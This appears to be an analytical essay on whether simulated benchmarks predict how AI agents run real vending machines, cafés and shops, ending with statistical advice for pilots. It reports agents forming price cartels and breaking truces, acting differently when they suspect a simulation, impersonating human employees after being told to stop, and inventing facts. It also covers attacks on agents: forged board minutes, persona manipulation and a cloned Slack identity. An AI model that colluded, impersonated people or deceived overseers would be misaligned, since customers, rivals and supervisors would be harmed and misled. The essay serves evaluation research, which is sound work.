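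Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models. Andon Labs found none of their deception, and although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, it did so less often. It was often aware that it was in a simulation, which sometimes led it to consider what penalty the designers might have programmed. When it declined to collude, it tended to give the risk of breaking a rule as the reason. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had turned down similar offers on the grounds that honesty mattered more than a short-term gain.

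Fable 5 moved back towards the earlier pattern. In a set of business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten, so the difference is only suggestive. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In another, it called price-fixing wrong "even in a simulation" but later considered a pricing agreement that it could disguise, so its belief about the simulation can't fully explain its behaviour.

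Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and paid $8.54 in refunds over the six games. It came second in Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest balance in the contest, $11,182, but that was its average in solo runs.

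Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Andon Labs ran it against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, neither of which colluded. Opus 5 had faced GPT-5.6 Sol, which itself suggested a minimum price. The rivals changed along with the model, so some of the improvement may be due to that change. Four games between Opus 5.5 and the old rivals would help to show how much.

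Reports also disagree about whether the models knew they were in a simulation. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* states that they did, while Vending Times reports Petersson's view that this is unclear. A tester can count the runs in which a model writes about a simulation, but a model may suspect one without mentioning it, and a passing remark about a game may not affect what it does next.

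This makes bad conduct hard to interpret. A model that cheats because it believes its customers are fictional might treat real ones fairly, or it might be using the simulation as an excuse and would find another in a real shop. Good conduct is just as hard to interpret. If Opus 4.8 refuses to collude because it expects a penalty, it may collude in a real market where nobody seems to be checking. So if the models' written reasons are their real ones, a clean record in simulation is weaker evidence of good conduct in a real market for Opus 4.8 than for Sonnet 4.5.

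The benchmark's instructions also put pressure on the agent by telling it that only its final bank balance will count. Slides published by AI Engineer (2026) show that the company aims to create incentives without forcing any behaviour. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model might do under pressure, but the resulting rates are a poor forecast for a shop whose owner also wants to stay on good terms with customers.

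A partial remedy is to run the same scene twice, once as usual and once with the obvious signs of a simulation removed, and compare how often the agent misbehaves. If the two rates are close, it matters less whether the agent recognizes the simulation. A large difference would mean that the simulated rate can't be used to predict how the agent will behave in a shop. Either way, the kinds of misconduct that appear are still a useful list of things to guard against in a pilot.

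### Two trials in which real work gave a different answer

Two randomised trials show that benchmarks can mislead about real work, but nobody knows how often they do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports one of these trials. In it, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they already knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools.

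By then AI models were solving a large share of the problems on coding benchmarks, and the programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The benchmarks scored whether code passed automatic tests, while these programmers had to meet the standards of large projects and review and repair what the tools produced.

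METR repeated its trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial. The original result was dated within a year, and programmers' reluctance to work without AI made it harder to update.

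In the second trial, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly gave 153 beginners working in a biology laboratory either language models and the internet or the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Models had already scored above expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, which suggested that they would help beginners a great deal. In the laboratory, 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them.

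So few people finished in either group that this measure was unlikely to show a moderate benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial therefore can't rule out a small harm or a large benefit. It is still evidence against the idea that a model that scores well on written questions can turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

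Both trials measured people who used AI, whereas a shop agent makes its own decisions, so the size of the gap between benchmark and trial results doesn't apply to it. The reasons for the gap might, because a shop agent also depends on people to carry out its instructions by hand, and its work has to meet standards that no automatic score includes. But these two trials are well known partly because their results were surprising. Trials that agreed with the benchmarks would have attracted less notice, so these two can't show how common disagreement is.

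### How to compare the same agents in both settings

No published study has run the same agents in a simulated shop and a real one and compared the results. Shi and colleagues' check used real shelves, but no agent had chosen what was on them. By August 2025, Andon Labs had six models working in its seven office machines and could compare their results there with their scores on its benchmark. But the sites had different customers and staff regularly stepped in, so a machine's profit would depend on much more than the model.

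A direct check of whether simulation predicts field results would need at least four models with clearly different simulation scores. Four models can finish in 24 orders, so the simulation and field rankings would match exactly by chance about 4% of the time, compared with about 17% for three models. Each model should have the same scaffold, instructions and opening balance in both settings. The group should write down its forecasts before the shops open, including the models' ranking, their monthly sales and how often each will refuse a refund.

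Four similar office machines would be enough if the models rotate. Over four months, each model runs each machine for one month, and staff reset the stock and prices at every change. A busy site then helps every model equally. Customers shouldn't know which model is running the machine, and staff should follow a written rule about when to intervene, since rescuing the weakest agent would hide the difference the group is trying to measure.

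In AutoVend's sales records, machines sold about 12 items a day on average, and daily sales at a typical machine varied by about two thirds of the average even after allowing for the day of the week. Over a month, chance alone would therefore move a machine's sales by about 16% in either direction. With four machine-months for each model, the uncertainty in the sales difference between two models would be about 11%. The check could distinguish models whose sales differ by 25% or more, but not models whose sales differ by only 10%.

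New models would probably appear during those four months. That matters less here than in an ordinary pilot, because the check tests the simulator, and if it ranks four older models correctly, the group can place some trust in its ranking of newer ones. If the ranking holds but the sales figures are wrong, the group can choose models in simulation and use pilots only to estimate income. If the ranking is wrong too, simulation is still useful for finding faults in a scaffold, but the group would need to test the candidate models in a real shop to choose one for it.

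## What real customers, staff and officials bring out

Until somebody runs the same agents in both a simulated shop and a real one, the best evidence of what a pilot adds is its record of incidents, in which an agent did something unwanted or unforeseen. A useful test for each incident is whether a simulator could have produced it without its designers anticipating it. The simulator would have to generate the action that triggered the agent's behavior, leave the agent free to respond as it did in the shop, and detect the harm. A simulator that can only replay the incident afterwards fails this test, because almost any incident is easy to script once it is known.

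### Customers who treat the shop as a game

The agent lost money on tungsten cubes in Anthropic's office because it quoted prices without finding out what the cubes would cost. Anthropic reports that customers also talked it into issuing discount codes, which many others then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff a 25% discount when staff made up 99% of its customers. The agent replied that this was an excellent point and later announced that it would drop the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

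Haggling is easy to foresee. A designer who let simulated customers talk to the agent would probably have some of them ask for a lower price, and the cost would show in the final balance. The problem with the cubes is harder to foresee. In Vending-Bench an agent sells only what is already in the machine, so it has seen the wholesale price before it sets its own. The office agent also answered requests for goods it had not yet bought, so it could promise a price before it knew the cost.

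For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic let the agent see what it had paid for each item and told it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. It also added Seymour Cash, a second agent that acted as chief executive. Anthropic found that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved more than 800 requests for lenient treatment, about eight times as many as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, so a tester who tracked only discounts would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

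Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes a worse case, from an office machine run by Claude Sonnet 4. The agent launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and confirmed that price for a Tesla Cybertruck. One customer saw nothing he wanted and asked to buy credit for later, so the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer then asked for a thousand of these. The agent first read this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000. When he corrected the arithmetic, it agreed to $50,000 of credit, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

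A customer had earlier persuaded the agent to put a trust score and a business score in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent gave those scores priority over profit. The agent worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 against $40 of revenue only after somebody asked whether the Happy Hour was affordable. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders, but its message still counted the $1,000 as a cash injection.

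A language model playing a customer might well have asked for credit, but the simulation would also have to track what the shop owes. Vending-Bench 2 counts only money in the bank, so if a simulated customer had paid $1,000 for $50,000 of store credit on the last day, the agent's score would have risen by $1,000.

The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tested the agent harder than any office had. In November 2025 Anthropic, whose own staff were losing interest in tricking the shop, lent the newspaper a vending machine for three weeks. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima carries, the agent kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could write to it, but then the newspaper gave nearly 70 journalists access. Katherine Long spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a one-day free-for-all. A colleague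 then told it that it had broken a company rule, which he had made up, and must stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, gave them all away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, Anthropic moved the shop from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash. The two agents refused price cuts for a while. Long then came back with a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purposes included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also had forged minutes of a meeting in which the board suspended Cash's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales. The shop agent told Cash, and after they discussed it, Cash accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

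A simulator could include a forged document, and designers with security experience would think of it. The journalists' persistence would be harder to simulate. They watched one another's attempts in a shared channel, and Long returned with a new approach when the first stopped working. In Anthropic's own office, staff got tired of asking for discounts and tried other tricks. Simulated customers, by contrast, usually start afresh in every run and tend to be too cooperative.

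Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that the agent might have unravelled because its context window, the text it can take in at once, had filled up with instructions and conversation. A tester can check that explanation without journalists, by showing the same forged minutes to an agent on its first simulated day and on its twentieth and comparing the responses. Anthropic also told Stern that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones its customers use, so it may have been easier for the newsroom to fool than an ordinary product.

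Some customers exploited the scaffold instead of the model. Andon Labs' Slack connection showed the agent only each user's name. People in one office created a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and convinced the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The orders went no further because a person had to approve every purchase. A simulator would almost certainly have missed this because it replaces the real Slack connection with its own messaging.

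Real customers don't always get what they want, though. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* follows a visitor to Andon Market who tried to confuse Luna. He could not get a discount on a $75 hoodie or get Luna to reveal its margins. He had one visit, while Long had hours, and Luna ran on a newer model, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

### Requests that nobody planned for

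An engineer at Anthropic asked the shop agent whether it would contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Seymour Cash was enthusiastic and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer, not the shop, would buy the onions in January, and whichever side had gained from the change in price would pay the other the difference. At $0.80 a pound, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would have paid him $60, and at $0.50 he would have paid the shop $60.

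Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts in the United States. The law also covers bets on film box office receipts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised, but an agent this agreeable might have done the same whatever law the employee had named.

Designers who had never heard of the onion law would not have written the request, and a language model playing a customer probably would not have come up with it. Even if it had, the simulation would have needed a way to detect that the contract was illegal, since no money was lost. Another language model could do that if instructed to check each agreement against the law. It took real people to find this contract, but a group that knows about it can now test its agent on a whole list of illegal contracts.

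Staff also tried to buy gold bars below the market price, which a simulation designer could predict more easily. Other unplanned requests were chances to make money. A customer in Anthropic's office offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, but the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, did better. A customer paid it $952 for 300 free-coffee codes that he could give away, or about $3.17 a cup. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts the café's income in its first two weeks at about $4,659, so these two deals were worth more than a quarter of that. Customers simulated with a sales formula never propose deals, so a simulation that uses one can underrate an agent that is good at making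 them.

### Colleagues and loose procedures

When an employee told the agent in Anthropic's office that people were taking items from the fridge without paying, it asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment. It had no way of knowing who they were. It then offered the employee $10 an hour to become its security officer. Another employee pointed out that this was well below California's minimum wage and that the agent had no authority to employ anyone. The agent replied that its chief executive would have had to approve the job anyway.

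In the original Vending-Bench, stock leaves the machine only through sales calculated by a formula, so nothing is ever stolen. Adding theft would be simple, and any shopkeeper would suggest it if asked. The job offer is less likely to turn up, because the agent made it in a chat message, and a program that records only orders, prices and payments would not flag it. A person or another model would have to read what the agent promised and check it against the law.

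The strangest of these cases is the vote over the chief executive's name. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and the agent accepted this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", and the agent announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the trial had to restore Seymour Cash to the post.

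The Decoder reports that an employee convinced the agent that someone called Big Mihir had been elected as the new manager. In Anthropic's account, the employee lied about the votes, but the agent itself confused choosing a name for the chief executive with choosing who would hold the post. A tester who scripted the incident from The Decoder's shorter version would test whether the agent believes a false election result, and could miss this confusion. Detailed records of a pilot are therefore worth keeping even when an incident seems simple.

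Several language models in a group chat might produce similar confusion if asked to hold a vote, but a designer would probably have had no reason to set that up before the event. Andon Labs has also seen an agent create its own board of directors and make a trusted customer its chairman, so confusion about who is in charge was not limited to one office.

### Employees, suppliers and officials

Luna's main weakness as a manager was that it agreed to everything. In Andon Market's first four months, it approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that forced the shop to close because nobody was there to open it. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* also reports that Luna offered a worker a pay advance through Venmo, where it had no account, and posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. *An AI store manager just fired its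 first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot an attendance policy it had written.

A rota for three people is easy to simulate. The program can submit time-off requests and check whether each shift is still covered, and an agent that always agrees would fail within a few simulated weeks. Vending-Bench didn't show this because a sub-agent that never asks for time off does its restocking. The shop trial exposed this gap, but the benchmark's designers could have filled it by asking any shop manager what goes wrong.

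Luna also kept ordering candles. The Star reports that it bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. At the café, Mona over-ordered on a larger scale, buying 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny room, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). It placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and paid for emergency grocery deliveries instead. One came at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it.

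Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon Labs, told AP that the ordering errors probably come from the limited context window, because the agent loses track of old orders once they drop out of it. If she is right, any long simulation with a storeroom should show the same failure, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overstocking in Vending-Bench was a similar failure. A bakery's daily deadline would also be simple to add to a simulation.

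In Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. To keep fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it then ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. A simulator would have accepted both orders unless its designers had listed the kitchen's equipment and what each food needs. The baristas already knew this, and learning it from them cost Andon Labs nothing extra.

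Mona also obtained permits for the café's food handling and outdoor seating. It applied for the outdoor seating through the police's online service and attached a sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the sketch back for revision. A language model playing the police might have approved it, since the model would not have seen the street either.

When Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing office, it signed as an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. Staff told it to stop, but it did it again under another colleague's name. Agents also lie to get results in simulation. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lied to a supplier. But if a simulated official always replies the next day, an agent has no reason to sign as someone else. To test for this in simulation, designers would have to make the office slow and tell the agent who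 its colleagues are.

Timing causes smaller problems too. Mona works in cycles of about 30 minutes and is dormant in between, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026). A visitor who had walked past the entrance twice emailed Mona about the signs and got no answer while he was there. A barista quoted in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* complained that Mona messages him throughout the night, forgets his holiday requests and asks him to pay for purchases himself. In Vending-Bench the clock moves only when the agent acts, so nobody waits for the agent, and it has no one whose evenings the agent could interrupt.

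### Trouble that comes with long running

Customers and staff had little to do with some incidents. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, the agent in Anthropic's office described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, which had no such employee. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon.

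The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes. The agent became alarmed and tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place, where somebody said that Anthropic had altered it to believe it was human as a joke. After telling employees this, it went back to normal.

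Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. It mentions that the set-up misled the agent in some ways, for instance by presenting Slack messages as email. People contributed, since the agent got worse after they contradicted it. But the agent's first fabrication came before anyone had objected, and a simulated colleague could have objected just as well. Something similar had already happened in the simulated Vending-Bench, where an agent reported its daily fee to the FBI. Only reruns could show how often such episodes are likely to happen.

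The all-night exchanges between agents depended even less on the real-world setting. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the shop agent and Seymour Cash had spent the night congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this. Anthropic compares the exchanges with a drift into spiritual talk described in its system card for Claude 4, the safety document published with that model. That drift appeared in test conversations between copies of Claude, with no shop involved.

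Andon Labs' staff handled refunds for its own machines by hand, and once they did not respond for some time while customers were asking for their money. The chief executive agent wrote in capital letters in its reasoning about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created dozens of pointless notes and tasks. Andon Labs writes that in extreme cases this sort of escalation stops agents from using their tools properly, although none of them ever acted on the grand language by trying to seize power. Half an hour of silence from a supervisor would be very easy to simulate.

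### Whether simulations "only get you so far"

Anthropic says Project Vend exposed it to a variety of unexpected situations. The harder parts of Vending-Bench 2 support the case for real-world trials, since Andon Labs based them on trouble with its own machines. Anthropic also cites the cloned Slack profile as evidence that security flaws are hard to find before deployment, but concedes that better foresight could easily have prevented that one.

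Simulation can also lead testers to prepare for the wrong danger. In Andon Labs' simulated markets, Claude Fable 5 often formed price cartels. In July 2026 the same model was running Andon Market when an employee who had warned of being half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna recorded no issue. These findings don't conflict, since one concerns rivals and the other a member of staff, but a group that had seen only the simulated results would probably have prepared for a ruthless shopkeeper rather than a permissive one. According to etailment, Lukas Petersson noted that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests.

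The counterargument is that dozens of odd stories have only a few causes. The agent tries to please whoever is writing to it, loses information that drops out of its context window, and makes things up when it lacks a fact. None of these depends on a real shop. Andon Labs' founders drew out their examples of invented facts by asking questions in Slack, with no customers involved. GPT-5 described a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts that it did not have, and kept claiming to have it through several rounds of questions. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, invented four named members of a pricing team and, on another occasion, a safety inspection report complete with findings. A script of five or six questions would have produced the same examples in an afternoon.

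AP mentions that a simulated vending business had already exposed agents that promised refunds and never paid them. With replays of the kind Andon Labs uses, a group can also test how an agent treats a late employee without waiting for another employee to be late.

Which side is right depends on what the group needs to know. A model developer who wants to train away the habit of agreeing to everything needs to know its cause, and can study that in simulation with as many examples as it likes. A company about to open a shop needs to know how the habit will lead it to lose money or break a law. Those problems arose through a messaging integration, an unrecorded debt, a law from 1958 and a kitchen without a stove, and were much harder to guess than the habit itself.

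### Found by real people, or only believed because of them

Sorted this way, the incidents fall into two groups, with one case between them.

| Kind of incident | What the real people were needed for |
|---|---|
| Unplanned requests, such as the onion contract and the café's coffee codes | To discover it |
| Flaws in the real connections, such as the cloned Slack profile | To discover it |
| Muddled authority in a group, such as the Mihir vote | To discover it |
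| Physical and official facts nobody had written down, such as the missing stove | To discover it |
| Organised attacks over days, as in the newsroom | To discover the route; a forged document alone could have been scripted |
| Discounts, giveaways and leave granted to anyone who asks | Only to believe it |
| Invented tools, colleagues and documents | Only to believe it |
| Duplicate orders and missed deadlines | Only to believe it |
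| Identity confusion and runaway talk between agents | Only to believe it |

A real-world trial is still useful for convincing people that a failure isn't just a product of simulation. A developer can dismiss a simulated giveaway by saying the model had guessed it was in a game, but that excuse is much weaker when an agent has given real goods to colleagues standing by the fridge. One clear case is enough to convince people, though, and the newsroom, the office machines and the two shops have already supplied one for every row in the lower half of the table. If a new pilot would mostly produce more such cases, a few hundred dollars of simulation could measure the same behaviour better and for less money.

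A pilot can still be worth its cost for the upper half, where the incidents depend on the place. Anthropic's engineers knew how to ask for a futures contract, and a Stockholm barista knew what happens to an egg in a high-speed oven. People in a hospital or railway station shop would have different requests and different rules to break.

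## Running a pilot so that it teaches more, and deciding when to stop

A shop in a hospital or a railway station would bring out incidents that no office has produced. But it would still be one shop with one history, and an incident there would show only that the agent can do something, not how often it would do it or why.

Andon Labs ran into this problem with one of its AI-run radio stations. A listener asked the station's agent, which ran on Gemini, to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches in the Second World War, and the agent played it. Andon Labs later replayed the request 25 times per model on copies of the station, which showed how often each model would play the song, something the single live request could not show. According to Petersson, Grok 4.3 played it in more than 90% of its trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played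 it. In some trials Gemini acknowledged the song's history and the need for care, then played it anyway.

### Why Project Vend improved

It is even harder to tell what caused an improvement. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic wanted to see how simulated research carries over to the physical world, and one model in one shop was enough for a first look. The second phase was meant to test whether the agent had become better at running a shop, which requires a comparison.

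The shop improved, and Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But by then almost everything about the shop had changed. Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had rewritten the instructions. The agent now had a database of customers and orders, a record of what each item had cost, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also worked with two new agents, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, and Clothius, which designed and sold custom T-shirts and other branded goods. New machines opened in San Francisco, New York and London, and the profit chart combines all the sites, so some of the rise may come from having more machines. Anthropic kept changing the set-up and concedes that the phases weren't clearly separated.

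Most of the results therefore have more than one plausible cause.

| Result | Anthropic's main explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic prices and delivery times | A rule that the agent must research both before it answers a request | Newer models; cost data on every item |
| Discounts down by about 80% | Better prompts | Newer models; the chief executive; customers who had tired of asking |
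| Profit on some tungsten cubes | Clothius and its design tools | A laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought |

Discounts fell after Cash arrived, but Anthropic doubts that Cash caused the fall and suggests that the business may have made money in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same model as the shop agent, had many of the same blind spots and approved most requests for leniency. The approval step could still have helped if the agent stopped proposing discounts that it expected Cash to refuse, but requests the agent never made would not appear in any log. Anthropic could have tested this by tossing a coin each fortnight to decide whether to switch Cash on or off.

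Andon Labs had the same difficulty at its Stockholm café. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6,000 there in a few months (Petersson does not name the currency) before Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5. After about a month, GPT-5.5 seemed to be doing better, though the café's cumulative result, excluding fixed costs, was still negative. But Gemini had run the café while newspapers were writing about it and the crowds were unusual, and business was quieter when GPT-5.5 took over. Petersson says the environment is too messy for a clear comparison.

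The café also shows that a pilot yields no information about settings nobody has tried. When Andon Labs asked the GPT-5.5 agent to justify the café's opening hours, the agent analysed past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them. But the café had never been open at any other time. A group that wants to learn about opening hours or prices has to plan variations in them before the pilot begins.

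A trial with real goods can identify causes if its designers plan for that. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them in the company's Slack. Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, but people exchanged the actual goods from only one copy, which had 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other copies, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, as their agent. Because the assignment was random, Anthropic could attribute the differences to the model. People with Opus completed about two more deals each, and the same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller's agent.

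Anthropic could run that market four times because the employees took no part after the interview. Customers in a shop talk to the agent themselves and remember what it did yesterday, so a shop can't repeat a week with the same people. The operator can still randomly choose which version of the agent runs the shop in a given fortnight. Giving different versions to different customers at one site is riskier because customers share information, as they did with discount codes in Anthropic's office.

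### What it means never to have seen a failure

Pilot reports also cover things that did not happen. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines, six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. It reported that no agent had tried to collect sensitive information from customers or had refused maintenance or a shutdown. How reassuring this is depends on how often the agents had the chance to do these things.

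Surgeons face the same question about a complication they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for this. If something has not happened to any of n patients, and n is more than 30, its true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. In a pilot, if each user has a chance p of meeting a failure, the chance that none of 500 users meets it is (1 − p)^500. That falls to 5% when p is about 3/500, which is where the 3 in the rule comes from. So a failure that none of 500 users has met probably affects fewer than 0.6% of users.

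The rule assumes that the users are independent, and colleagues in one office are not. They share tricks in the same channel and deal with the same agent, which has the same instructions and the same history. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the sample:

effective number of users = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of users per site, and ρ (rho) measures how much users at one site resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 500 users at seven sites, m is about 71. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is about 8, so the 500 users provide about as much information as 62 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.6% to about 4.8%.

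| Similarity of users at a site (ρ) | 500 users at seven sites count as | Highest plausible rate of an unseen failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 293 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 62 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 7 | about 35% (from the exact formula, since 7 is too few for the rule) |

No one has published a value of ρ for shop agents, so 0.1 is only an assumption. A group can estimate its own value from a failure that occurred at several sites. For example, if an average of 20% of users talked the agent into selling below cost, and the rate at a typical site differed from that average by 13 percentage points after allowing for chance, then ρ is about 0.1 for that failure.

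Under this formula, adding sites also helps much more than adding users. Doubling the users at the same seven sites to 1,000 raises the effective number only from 62 to 66. If the same 500 users came from fourteen sites, the effective number would be 112, and the limit would fall to 2.7%. Treating Andon Labs' seven machines as seven sites is generous, because some offices may have had more than one machine.

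Claims about a single model are much weaker. If the six models had shared the users equally, each would have had about 83 users, mostly at one site. With ρ at 0.1, those 83 give about as much information as nine independent users, so a failure that never appeared with that model could still affect more than a quarter of its users.

Some failures should be counted against the number of opportunities for them to happen, rather than the number of users. For an agent that might resist shutdown, that means counting how often somebody has tried to shut it down, which Andon Labs' report does not give. Twenty shutdowns without resistance would still allow a refusal rate of up to 14%. The calculation also assumes that staff notice every failure. The language models that checked the agents' output in real time saw only a short stretch of it and often couldn't verify whether an agent was telling the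 truth. If the checks catch only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

### Deciding when to stop

A pilot may be worth continuing while it still produces new kinds of incidents, but probably not once it mostly repeats known ones. The Good–Turing estimate gives the rough chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. It is the number of incidents that are the only one of their kind so far, divided by the total number of incidents. If 10 of 40 incidents are one-offs, that chance is about 25%.

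The reason is that if we set aside each of the 40 incidents in turn, we find something similar among the other 39 for all but the 10 one-offs. Each of those 10 would have been a surprise if it had come last.

To turn this into a stopping rule, the group decides before opening how much it would pay to discover one more kind of incident. Suppose an office machine uses about $3,000 of staff time every four weeks, as in the earlier cost estimate, and produces ten incidents in that time. If the estimated chance that an incident will be a new kind is 25%, the next four weeks should bring two or three new kinds, at about $1,200 each. At 5%, they should bring half a new kind on average, or $6,000 per new kind. A group willing to pay $3,000 per new kind would stop when the estimate falls below 10%. An estimate based on 40 incidents can easily be off by ten percentage points, so the group should wait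 until it has stayed below 10% for two periods in a row.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **Incidents are independent.** A journalist who sends 140 messages to break the agent has caused one incident, not dozens.
- **The kinds stay the same.** If "gave something away" is one kind, there will be few one-offs, and if every sort of discount is its own kind, there will be many. The group should define the kinds early and recount everything if it changes them.
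- **The mix of incidents is stable.** The next incident has to come from the same model, tools and customers as the earlier ones.

The last assumption fails when the model changes. Under Gemini, the Stockholm café agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. Under GPT-5.5, it refused a free item to an influencer who offered to advertise the café to a claimed 17,000 followers, which Petersson thought might have been worthwhile. Forty incidents of Gemini's generosity would have helped little in predicting that refusal. After a change of model, the group should keep its list of known kinds of incident but restart the count. The first incident in a new count is always a one-off, so the estimate starts at 100% and means little until there are at least 20 incidents.

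Customers can change too. Anthropic's staff eventually tired of tricking the shop, and an estimate made at that point would probably have been low, but only because those colleagues had run out of ideas. The Wall Street Journal's journalists soon found new ways to trick it. When the estimate falls, a group can therefore move the agent to new customers and start another count instead of closing the pilot.

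The stopping rule also doesn't account for how serious an incident is. Finding one dangerous failure may be worth more than a month of new but harmless incidents, even if that month costs little, and the pilot is unlikely to produce the dangerous failure. For rare and serious failures, it is better to spend the money trying to provoke them in simulation than running the pilot for another month.

### Setting up the pilot

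Before the shop opens, the group should write down the monthly sales it expects, the number of sales below cost, how often staff will have to step in and which incidents are likely. Without this record, it is hard to judge afterwards which incidents a designer could have foreseen. If nine in ten of the incidents that occurred were on the list, the group could have studied those in simulation.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the same practice on a much larger scale. OpenAI recorded forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show each of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, then compared them with real use after the release. To make the forecasts, it took earlier conversations with users and replaced the old model's reply with one from the new model. Across this and earlier models, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5,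 and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The forecasts for the earlier models are weaker evidence because OpenAI made them in hindsight.

The group should then freeze the model, instructions and tools for a stated period. If staff have to make an urgent repair, they should log the date and treat it as the start of a new period. At ten incidents a month, one machine would need four months to reach 40 incidents, and a newer model may well appear before then. Four machines at different sites would reach 40 in a month and serve a more varied group of users, so a short pilot at several sites is better than a long one at a single site.

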